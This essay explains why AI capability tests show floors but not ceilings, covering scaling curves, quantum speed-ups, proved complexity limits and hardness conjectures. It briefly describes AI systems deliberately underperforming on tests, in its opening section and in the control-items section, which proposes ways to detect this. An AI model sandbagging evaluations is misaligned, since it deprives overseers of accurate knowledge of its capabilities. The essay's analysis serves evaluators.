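# How well capability tests can bound the power of unknown algorithms and quantum hardware

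## Tests that show a capability and tests that rule one out

A capability test is a set of tasks given to a system under stated conditions to estimate what it can do. Cryptographers publish large numbers and wait to see who can factor them. Laboratories give AI models mathematics problems, or flawed software to break into. People draw two kinds of conclusion from the results, and the two are easy to confuse. A success shows that the system can do the task. A failure is often taken as reassurance. For example, if nobody has factored one of the larger published numbers, people infer that codes relying on still larger numbers are safe for now. Security decisions usually depend on this second kind of conclusion, which is much harder to support than the first.

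A *capability floor* is what a system has shown it can do, and a *capability ceiling* is a claimed limit on what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that tests of AI systems establish floors but not ceilings. A model that finds a security flaw has shown that it can find at least that one. When a model fails to find one, the testers have no principled way to tell whether they drew out the best it could do. Even the floor is narrower than it looks. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real work does not come from that set. When a system answers every question, as the best models now do on many benchmarks, the score does not show how much harder the questions could have been before it began to fail.

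*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts one philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition covers attempts that nobody made, whereas a test records only what happened on particular occasions with particular tools. A system may also underperform deliberately. As *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues, a strong examinee can reproduce the answers that a tester expects from a weak one, however hard the tester presses.

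### Method, computation and time

S(m, c, t) is the largest puzzle that a machine solves with method m and computing speed c within time t. A test measures S for one choice of m, c and t, which gives a floor on the system's capability. A ceiling is an upper bound on S over every method the system might use and all the computation and time it might get. An investigator can check computation and time by counting the machines and looking at the clock, but cannot list methods that nobody has yet found.

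Researchers have measured how much a better method can add to an unchanged machine. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a "time leap challenge" that Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran in 2020 with SAT solvers, programs that look for a setting of true-or-false variables that satisfies a list of constraints. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two pairings solved about the same number of problems, so the newer software made up for about two decades of hardware progress. A similar swap in linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under linear constraints, showed that hardware had become about 20 times faster and algorithms about 9 times better. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that algorithms improved about fiftyfold for problems where some of the quantities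 must be whole numbers.

These gains are very uneven. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises Sherry and Thompson's 2021 study of 113 algorithm problems. Of these, 14% had improved dramatically, between 30% and 43% had improved at least as fast as computer hardware, and around half had barely improved. Some of the stagnation is permanent, because proofs show that for many problems no method exists whose computing requirements grow more slowly. A tester who assumes that methods will not improve will therefore be right about some tasks and badly wrong about others, and past averages do not show which.

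AI algorithms have improved steadily enough for researchers to quote a yearly rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of three to six each year. The paper compares the effect to owning more hardware. At a factor of three, a fixed stock of chips could do after four years what would have taken 81 times as many chips at the start.

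People can also find a better method after training, without changing the model. Barnett and Thiergart describe an older case in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory) on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies it with tools and organises its attempts. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the original 5% as an upper limit would have underestimated the model's possible success rate by a factor of twenty.

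*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out what a system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that leaves out its elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration." Testing can sometimes support a modest ceiling on capability. If the testers are better at elicitation than any likely attacker, and have tools that attackers lack, their failure to get a dangerous result is evidence that attackers will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, but doubt that current testing meets the condition. The ceiling would no longer hold once an outsider had a better method than the testers.

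### How cost grows with size

To draw conclusions about larger puzzles from a solved one, we need a *scaling curve*, which describes how a method's work, counted in elementary steps, grows with the size of the problem. Size is usually a count, written n, such as the number of variables in a logic puzzle or digits in a number.

An algorithm's work is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. Doubling n then multiplies the work by a fixed factor, which is 4 for n^2 and 64 for n^6. The work is *exponential* if adding a fixed amount to n multiplies it by a fixed factor. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps takes twice as many with each extra variable. *Subexponential* work grows more slowly than any exponential, and people usually reserve the term for work that eventually outgrows every polynomial, such as 2 raised to the square root of n.

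| Size n | n^2 (polynomial) | 2^√n (subexponential) | 2^n (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 400 | 160,000 | about 1 million | about 10^120 |
| 900 | 810,000 | about 1 billion | about 10^271 |

At input sizes 16 and 100, the subexponential method needs the least computation of the three. It needs more than the polynomial method only above size 256, so a tester who stopped at size 100 would rank the two in the wrong order for large inputs. Such curves also usually describe the hardest inputs of each size. Genewein and colleagues point out that practical solutions, which are often approximate, can do well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

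For most tasks, the curve testers have in mind is that of a *reference method*, the best published method for the task. They use it to decide how hard a task is, or to estimate the computing power behind a solved task. Both uses give wrong results if the system has a better method, and published methods do get replaced. For about 25 years, many researchers assumed that a large family of logic puzzles could be solved only by exponential-time methods. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies relied on this assumption. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved it, as Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports, and both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics.

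### What a quantum computer changes

A different kind of machine can also change how fast the required computation grows as a problem gets larger. An ordinary, or *classical*, computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses *qubits*, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition. A number called an amplitude describes how much each possibility contributes. A register of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, and a single operation can change all of them. But measuring the register returns only one string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and the rest of the information is lost. The machine therefore can't simply try every answer at once and pick the right one. If the amplitudes are spread evenly, measuring is no better than guessing. Quantum computers are useful because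 of *interference*. Amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so different routes to the same string can cancel or reinforce each other. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations that makes the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to right answers add up.

Over three decades of research, very large quantum speed-ups have appeared only where some global structure lets the algorithm concentrate amplitude on the correct answers, according to *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (2026). Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, relies on finding the period of a repeating sequence. An unordered list has no such pattern, and Grover's algorithm needs about √N looks to search a list of N items, a quadratic speed-up. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier proof that no quantum algorithm can do better. A blind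 search through 2^n candidates therefore takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is a huge saving but still exponential. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* recounts two results for yes-or-no questions where the input may be anything. Beals and colleagues proved in 1998 that the gain in the number of looks is at most a sixth power, and Ambainis and colleagues later showed that a fourth-power gain is possible. Aaronson and Ambainis sought a general theorem behind the pattern in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2014), and Turturean supplied the missing step with the help of an AI model in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question with T looks at its input, a classical algorithm can closely estimate its chance of answering yes, on most inputs, with a number of looks that is only polynomial in T. An exponential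 gain therefore needs rare, special inputs. Blanc and colleagues add that the matching statement is false for search problems, where the answer is an object rather than a yes or no.

### Two meanings of "lower bound"

The term "lower bound" has opposite meanings in AI evaluation and in complexity theory, the mathematical study of the resources that computation requires. In complexity theory, a lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain number of steps, so it limits how powerful a solver can be. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* uses the term in this sense. In AI evaluation, a lower bound is a capability floor, the minimum ability that a test has shown. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) uses this sense when it describes a company's test of its own model as a lower bound that an outsider with more computation or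 better tools can exceed.

"Upper bound" causes the reverse confusion. An upper bound on the number of steps needed to solve a problem usually comes from a method that solves it within that number, so it shows what a solver can do. But some evaluators use "upper bound" for the best performance they can get from a system. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses it for what an agent achieves with ample resources and with people removing incidental obstacles. Even with generous help, that result is only a higher floor, because someone else may still get better performance. "Floor" and "ceiling" avoid the confusion because both always refer to the system's ability.

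### One score, two curves

Suppose a system solves a puzzle of size 100 in one day, and nobody outside knows how. Can it solve a puzzle of size 200 in any reasonable time?

Suppose a system solves a puzzle of size 100 in one day. If its method takes 2^(n/2) steps for a puzzle of size n, the puzzle of size 100 took 2^50 steps and one of size 200 needs 2^100. The larger puzzle would therefore take 2^50 days, or about three trillion years. If its method takes n^6 steps, doubling the size multiplies the work by 2^6, and the larger puzzle would take 64 days. The observed result for size 100 is the same in both cases.

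The two readings also imply different machine speeds. On the exponential reading, the machine performed about 10^15 steps in the day, and on the polynomial reading, about 10^12. The same score could therefore come from a fast machine running a poor method or a slow machine running a good one. Knowing the hardware's speed would not show which reading is correct, because a method that takes 1,000 times n^6 steps has the same polynomial growth and would also take the faster machine about a day.

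Extra hardware also helps the two methods by very different amounts. With a machine a thousand times faster and the same single day, the system gets from size 100 to about size 120 using the exponential method, and to about 316 using the polynomial one. Limiting its access to chips would therefore have held it back very little in the exponential case and much more in the polynomial one. Changing the method has a larger effect than either of these hardware gains. At size 200, replacing the exponential method with the polynomial one on the same machine saves as much time as making the hardware about 2 × 10^16 times faster.

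Using the wrong curve can lead an observer to underestimate what a system can solve and then, once the system has solved it, to greatly overestimate the system's computing power. Suppose the system does solve size 200 in 64 days, and the observer takes the exponential method as the reference method. The observer will conclude that the system carried out 2^100 steps, about 10^30, and must have an implausible amount of hardware. With the polynomial method, it needed only 6.4 × 10^13 steps.

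More testing helps up to a point. At size 50 the exponential method would finish in under three thousandths of a second and the polynomial method in about 22 minutes, so timing the system on a smaller puzzle would tell them apart, provided it ran at full speed. But that would only identify the method the system used that day, over the sizes tested. The system could still switch to another method at size 200, or improve next year. Extending a measured trend is not safe by default, and AI calls for particular care because, as Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, predictions about deep learning, the technique behind current models, typically hold only within closely related settings. Choosing one curve over the other for untested sizes and unseen methods therefore needs some other justification.

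## Limits proved for every possible algorithm

The best justification for trusting a curve at untested sizes is a proof that no method can beat it. Such a proof, called a *cost lower bound*, applies within a stated model of computation, which lists what an algorithm may do and what resources each action uses. Since nobody can check every possible algorithm individually, the proof relies on something they all have in common, such as how many answers they must tell apart or how many places they can look. The bound therefore sets a capability ceiling for newly invented methods as well as published ones, but only within that model.

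### Answers that the input does not contain

Some limits hold for every algorithm because the input lacks the necessary information. In a *one-time pad*, the sender writes a message as bits, tosses a coin for each bit to make a key, and flips the message bits wherever the key has a 1. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts 1011. If the message was 0000, the key was 1011, and if the message was 1111, the key was 0100. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages fits exactly one key, and all 16 keys were equally likely, so the intercepted bits don't help the eavesdropper work out which message was sent. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this holds for messages of any length. More computing power would not help, because an eavesdropper who tried every key would end up with a list of every possible message.

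The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. American codebreakers read some Soviet one-time-pad messages in the 1940s because the Soviets had issued some pages of key twice. Combining two messages that share a key cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two texts, which a patient codebreaker can separate.

Counting gives a similar limit for sorting. A *comparison sort* orders items using only comparisons of which of two items is larger. A list of n items has n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and the sorter must distinguish them all. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons have at most 2^k combined outcomes. If 2^k is smaller than n!, two different orders will produce the same outcomes, and the sorter will get at least one of them wrong. It therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is about n log₂ n − 1.44n. The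 minimum is 22 comparisons for 10 items and 8,530 for 1,000. The same argument limits the chance of success with fewer comparisons. On a randomly shuffled list of 10 items, a sorter with only 15 comparisons finds the right order with a probability of at most 2^15/10!, or just under 1%.

The limit no longer applies if the sorter can do more than compare items. If the items are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the sorter can read each number and put it in the matching numbered slot without comparing numbers.

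### Limits on looking

Suppose one item in a list of N is marked, and the only way to find it is to check positions one at a time. If the item's position is random, k look-ups find it with probability k/N, and a full search takes about N/2 look-ups on average. On a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm needs about 0.79 × √N look-ups. For a million items, that is about 785, compared with about 500,000 for the classical search.

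*Elementary proofs of quantum lower bounds for element distinctness, k-sum and k-distinctness* (2026) credits Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani with the proof that quantum search of a list of N items needs on the order of √N look-ups. When any quantum algorithm makes T look-ups on a list where nothing is marked, each look-up spreads over the N places with amplitudes whose squares add up to 1, so over the whole run the squares add up to T. At least one place must therefore receive at most T/N of this total. If the item at that place is then marked, only the part of each look-up that falls there changes, by at most twice its amplitude. The amplitudes on that place have the largest possible sum when they are equal, at 1/√N per look-up, so the total change is at most 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the algorithm finishes in almost the same state whether or not the item is marked,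 and no measurement can reliably tell the difference.

Christof Zalka later proved that Grover's algorithm is exactly optimal, meaning that for any given number of look-ups, no quantum algorithm has a better chance of finding the item. His proof does not cover how long those look-ups would take on real machines.

A quantum computer needs about n^(2/3) look-ups to check whether a list of n items contains a repeat, or about 10,000 for a million items. A known algorithm achieves this limit. The 2026 paper gives a new elementary proof of the limit, which its authors found while working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

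### More time solves more problems

Query limits count only look-ups and ignore all other computation. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a limit on computation itself, the *time hierarchy theorem*, in 1965. It implies that some problems can be solved in, for example, n^3 steps but not in n^2.

The argument constructs a problem that can be solved within n^3 steps but not within n^2. A program D reads the text of another program, runs that program on that text for up to n^2 steps, and gives the opposite answer. If a program Q always agreed with D and finished within n^2 steps, then D, given the text of Q, would run Q on that text and give the opposite answer. Q and D would then disagree, so no such Q can exist. D itself takes somewhat longer than n^2 steps, because running another program step by step adds overhead, but it finishes well within n^3.

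This problem is artificial, and the theorem alone does not identify a useful task that is hard, though a further argument sometimes does. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 how to translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a chess position on a sufficiently large board. A program that could quickly decide who wins from every position on every size of board would let us solve all those problems quickly, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. Generalised chess therefore provably takes exponential time. Nobody has such an argument for factoring or most other tasks of practical interest. The theorem also concerns deterministic programs and does not carry over directly to randomised programs or quantum computers.

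### The arithmetic limits of November 2026

Strong limits on natural computing tasks were rare until AI models proved several in one week of November 2026. These limits concern *arithmetic circuits*, calculations that add and multiply variables and constants. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) describes how Leslie Valiant used this model to build an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the open question of whether every puzzle whose solution can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The class *VP* contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute. The class *VNP* contains VP and also certain enormous sums whose individual terms are easy to compute. Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the two classes differ.

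The standard example compares two formulas that look almost the same. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices both are sums of many products, and NDTV notes that a 13-by-13 matrix has more than six billion of them. A program can find the determinant without computing all those products, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. The program uses this operation to create zeros until the determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries. At size 13, this takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The permanent has no minus signs, and the same row operation can change its value.

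Root.cz (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, meaning that no family of arithmetic circuits computes the n-by-n permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially in n. Both companies provided their proofs in Lean, and three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* adds that Anthropic's theorem covers, in every number system, a polynomial that sums over all round trips through a network. It also says the theorem holds even for circuits that only approach the polynomial as a limit.

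*Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) restricts the permanent's status as a hardest problem in VNP to number systems of characteristic other than 2. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 equals 0, so adding and subtracting give the same result and the permanent equals the determinant.

The earlier limits were far weaker. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* recounts proofs that circuits with a fixed number of layers need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. For circuits of any depth, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* had singled out a limit as especially exciting that grows like n^2 log log n, barely more than the n^2 entries of the matrix. Another paper from November, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), still described the separation of VP from VNP as "far beyond current techniques." Experts can evidently underestimate progress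 on limits as well as on algorithms.

**Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes about n^3 operations. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that algorithms can approach. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that it is below 3 by multiplying 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight and repeating this on blocks of larger matrices. By 2024 the best upper bound on the exponent was about 2.371. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explains a version for every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations.

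On 24 November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the minimum. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) explains that for any power above 9/4, some algorithm stays within a constant times n to that power for all large n, while for any power below 9/4, no algorithm does.

Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a proof that no matrix multiplication method has an exponent below 9/4. The proof starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeats. A method with a lower exponent would provide identities for compressing many such networks into one, with independent lists sharing their table look-ups. Repeated compression would make the combined network smaller than the minimum that the proof establishes for this kind of list checking, which is a contradiction.

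The paper also gives limits at particular sizes. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that the *border rank* is at least n^(9/4). The border rank is the number of products needed by a scheme like Strassen's, which multiplies weighted sums of entries from one matrix by weighted sums from the other, even if the scheme only gets arbitrarily close to the right answer. The table compares that minimum with a 2025 scheme by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, which multiplies 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The figures for larger sizes come from applying the same scheme to blocks.

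| Matrix size n | Proved minimum number of products | AlphaEvolve's scheme | Textbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 48 | 64 |
| 64 | 11,586 | 110,592 | 262,144 |
| 1,024 | 5,931,642 | 254,803,968 | 1,073,741,824 |

The discrete Fourier transform converts a list of N samples, such as points in a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies in it. For about 60 years the standard method was the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N operations. Some recent improvements on it were tiny. A construction by Sussman, with numbers that Kartal worked out, reduced the power of log N from 1 to about 0.997. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) lowered it by a further six billionths. Together, the two reductions save about 1% of the operations for a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

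OpenAI's new method brings the power of log N as close as desired to one half. At a million samples, √log₂ N is about 4.5, while log₂ N is about 20. The same paper proves that a *linear circuit* needs at least a constant times N√log N gates. Each gate in such a circuit multiplies two available values by chosen weights and adds them, and the circuit may reuse every result. Kasanmascheff explains that a smaller circuit could produce only transforms that split into a part with few input-to-output connections and a correction built from few independent combinations of the inputs. The Fourier transform does not split that way. The limit also holds for the average number of gates per signal when a circuit processes many independent signals together. OpenAI checked both Fourier limits in Lean. Nobody has yet found a circuit that reaches N√log N up to a constant factor.

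### When the algorithm meets the limit

The best case for someone setting a test is a known algorithm that matches a proved limit. The algorithm shows that the task can be done in a certain number of steps, and the limit shows that no unknown method has a step count that grows more slowly. Within the model, this rules out the earlier puzzle in which one score fit two curves. Sorting comes close to this case. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 8,977 comparisons to sort 1,000 items, about 5% more than the proved minimum of 8,530. If an efficient system sorts 1,000 items by comparisons, a tester therefore knows almost exactly how many comparisons it needs in the worst case.

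If a gap remains between the proved lower bound and the best known algorithm, an estimate of the necessary work can be wrong by as much as that gap. Before October 2026, the matrix exponent could have been anything from 2 to 2.371. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.371 is about 170 times n^2, so an observer who used the best published exponent might have overestimated the necessary work by that factor. The new result closes the gap in the exponent but leaves constant factors open. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the October argument gave "no competitive finite matrix size." Pass (2026) has since built the algorithm explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but the exponent still describes growth as n tends to infinity. An algorithm that is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice is called a *galactic algorithm*, and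 a test-setter who assumed that a system was using one would badly underestimate the work behind a real answer.

A proved limit also lets an evaluator reject a claimed method without finding the mistake in it. In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun announced a construction with an exponent of 2 over every field. The Lean-checked minimum of 9/4 contradicts this, so the construction must fail somewhere. The Lean proof covers only the exponent. The count of half n^(9/4) at every size rests on the written argument, so an evaluator should put somewhat less weight on that count.

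### Ways around a proved limit

Many of these limits concern the hardest inputs of very large size, and may restrict a system little in practice. Chess programs beat every human on the ordinary 8-by-8 board, although perfect play on arbitrarily large boards provably takes exponential time. Similarly, VP ≠ VNP does not set a minimum number of operations for a 13-by-13 permanent. The definition adds up six billion products, but a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963 needs only about 100,000 multiplications. The number of multiplications still grows exponentially with the size of the matrix, which is consistent with VP ≠ VNP. A tester who had judged the difficulty from the definition would have overestimated it by a factor of tens of thousands.

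A system can also gain much by accepting a small error. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in the early 2000s that a randomised program can, in polynomial time, estimate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within, say, 1%. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to circuits that must produce the polynomial itself or come arbitrarily close to it.

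Checking whether AB = C for n-by-n matrices shows the same effect. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) proves that deterministic checking that is right on all real inputs has the same exponent as multiplication, so it is no easier than multiplying. But a randomized test by Rūsiņš Freivalds needs only about n^2 steps. It picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry. When the rest of r is fixed, switching the bit that multiplies this entry changes one component of A(Br) − Cr by the size of the entry. That component can therefore be zero for at most one of the bit's two values, so the test misses the error at most half the time. Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of a miss to less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that takes about 6 billion multiplications,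 while the textbook product takes a trillion. A test-setter can use this method to check answers that would take too long to recompute.

The general limit does not account for the structure of some inputs. If a signal contains only a few strong frequencies, a program can find them without reading every sample. Neural networks spend most of their computation on matrix products, but the exponent of 2.25 does not cap the efficiency of AI, because the networks work with rounded numbers, engineers can set many entries to zero, and a smaller network may give equally good answers.

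Limits can also change with the machine. A quantum computer applies the Fourier transform to 2^n amplitudes with about n^2 operations, far fewer than any linear circuit needs for a list of that length. This is possible because the result stays in amplitudes, which nobody can read out in full. The way we count memory can matter too. Earlier proofs had shown that programs with little memory must take longer on certain tasks. *Computing faster with a full memory* (2026) avoids such limits with *catalytic* algorithms, which borrow memory already full of other data and restore its contents at the end. These algorithms compute Fourier transforms in nearly linear time with very little free memory, so an evaluator who had counted only the free memory would have set the upper bound on performance too low.

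Real computers work on bits, and the proved limits for unrestricted circuits of logic gates are very small. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves that a circuit solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, needs at least about 17/7 gates per input bit, or about 2.4 million gates for an input of a million bits. An ordinary phone can perform that many operations in a fraction of a second. Every known method needs vastly more on the hardest large inputs. The belief that such puzzles are hard therefore rests on conjecture, and one prominent conjecture of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October.

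OpenAI's matrix paper has led to a slightly stronger limit. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the paper's proof also shows that checking a list for repeats takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier limits of this kind grew only in proportion to n. New algorithms can also lead to new limits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* points out that October's faster method for logic puzzles already implies a limit that grows faster than n for another, much harder class of problems. All these limits are still far too small to restrict a modern computer.

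Finally, a system may not need to do the hard task. Someone who wants to read a one-time-pad message can steal the key or photograph the sender's screen. The theorem limits only what anyone can learn from the intercepted text, so it doesn't guarantee that the message will stay secret.

### Control items with a known maximum score

Evaluators can also use proved limits to check the test itself, by including tasks on which no system can score above a known level. A higher score means that information has leaked or the test is broken. Limits on information and look-ups suit this purpose because they hold for random inputs of any size and account for lucky guesses. VP ≠ VNP would be a poor choice because it gives no maximum score at the input sizes a tester can use.

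Suppose the evaluator hides one marked item among a million places and lets the system look at 100 of them before naming one. For each trial, the evaluator's server picks a new position using a physical source of randomness. Until the system hits the marked place, every answer is "no", which only rules out the place it checked. The chance of success is therefore at most 101 in a million, counting the 100 look-ups and one final guess. In a test of 1,000 trials, three or more successes would occur by luck only about once in 6,000 tests. An evaluator who sees 50 successes should look for a readable answer file, a server that takes slightly longer to answer near the marked place, or a position carried over from an earlier trial.

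The same maximum applies if the system secretly has a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm has to look at many places in superposition, which is impossible when the server accepts and returns only ordinary bits. If the evaluator allowed 100 quantum look-ups, the maximum would rise to about 4% by Zalka's result, or 40 successes in 1,000 trials. The evaluator must also keep the list on the server. If the system received a program that generates the list, it could study the program, and the limit on look-ups would no longer apply.

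One-time pads make an even simpler control. The evaluator tosses a coin to choose between two messages of equal length, encrypts the chosen one with a fresh key, and asks the system which it was. Every system has exactly a 50% chance on each item. Over 100 items, a score of 65 or more has a probability of about 0.2%. A score of 35 or less is equally unlikely and just as revealing, because a system can do reliably worse than chance only if it has information about the right answers and avoids them. The control can therefore also expose deliberate underperformance by a system that has seen the key.

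A control detects only the leaks that affect it. New random items cannot have appeared in an AI model's training data, so a normal score on them is no evidence that the model had not seen the other questions. To detect whether it had, benchmark makers put a fixed random string, known as a *canary*, in the files that hold the questions. The chance of guessing a random 128-bit string is 1 in 2^128, so a model that can complete the string from memory has almost certainly trained on a copy of it, and probably on the questions stored with it.

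## Limits that rest on unproved conjectures

Proved limits cover sorting, look-ups and some arithmetic. For planning, routing and most code-breaking, nobody has proved a useful limit for ordinary computers. The limits people cite for machine intelligence on these tasks therefore rest on *hardness assumptions*, unproved beliefs that no algorithm solves a given problem efficiently. If an assumption is false, the limits that depend on it are unsupported, even if nobody has discovered the error yet.

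### What the conjectures forbid

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program answers correctly on every input, in a number of steps polynomial in the input's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problem in NP lies outside P. Most researchers believe it, but Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that they did not know where to start a proof. The proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart, does not settle whether P ≠ NP.

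3-SAT is the standard example of a hard NP problem. Its input is a list of clauses, each joining up to three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. For example, "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or not z" together require at least one variable to be true and at least one to be false. Six of the eight possible settings satisfy both clauses. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to NP and that a program can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) explains that an efficient method for one of these hardest problems would give efficient methods for the others.

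P ≠ NP rules out little at any particular input size. It would allow a 3-SAT method that takes 1.0001^n steps for n variables. This growth is exponential, but 300,000 variables would take only about ten trillion steps, which one processor could do in a few hours. Researchers have therefore proposed stronger hypotheses about how fast the number of steps must grow. In the table, ε is a fixed positive number, and each hypothesis implies the ones above it.

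| Hypothesis | What it says about n variables | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (1990) | For every ε, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH (1999) | For some ε, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps | False |
| Strong ETH | For every ε, there is a clause length k at which no method takes only 2^((1−ε)n) steps | False |

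All four ignore constant factors. ETH also leaves ε unspecified, so it too would have allowed the method that takes 1.0001^n steps. Strong ETH is closer than ETH to the belief that computers must try nearly every answer, because researchers already had randomised 3-SAT methods that take about 1.307^n steps, far fewer than 2^n. News reports often described ETH as that belief.

### Does hardness limit an AI?

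Keith Adams of the investment firm Pebblebed argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational hardness limits what an AI can do. Adams writes that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas complexity theory classifies a problem by all its possible solutions, however clever the solver. Many useful tasks are *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Examples are finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Adams proposes building barriers around AI out of such problems, as cryptographers do against code-breakers, and expects an AI to run into natural ones anyway. Forum posts shorten this to the claim that NP-hardness bounds a superintelligence.

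In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies to this kind of argument, mainly to the technologist Ramez Naam's version of it. Gwern breaks the argument into steps: an intelligent agent mostly faces NP-hard tasks; anyone can solve these only at small sizes; the best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals; it benefits only slightly more from solving them; and so it gains little in the long run. Gwern considers each step questionable or false.

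Like many of the proved limits, NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and real inputs are often much easier. Gwern cites a shortest round trip found through 85,900 cities, and a SAT solver that handled a planning problem with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million clauses. Trying every combination of values becomes infeasible at around 100 variables. This objection to relying on NP-hardness succeeds for natural tasks, but it is weaker for the barriers that Adams proposes, because whoever builds a barrier can choose the inputs. Cryptographers do this by picking random keys, so they need random inputs to be hard. P ≠ NP does not guarantee that, which is why codes depend on further assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring or of certain lattice problems.

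**Approximate answers.** By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from finding the shortest one. But a good result on one map doesn't guarantee good results on all maps, and for some problems, guaranteeing even an approximate answer is NP-hard. Approximation gives a code-breaker little help, because with a well-designed cipher, a key with a single wrong bit produces gibberish, just as a random key does.

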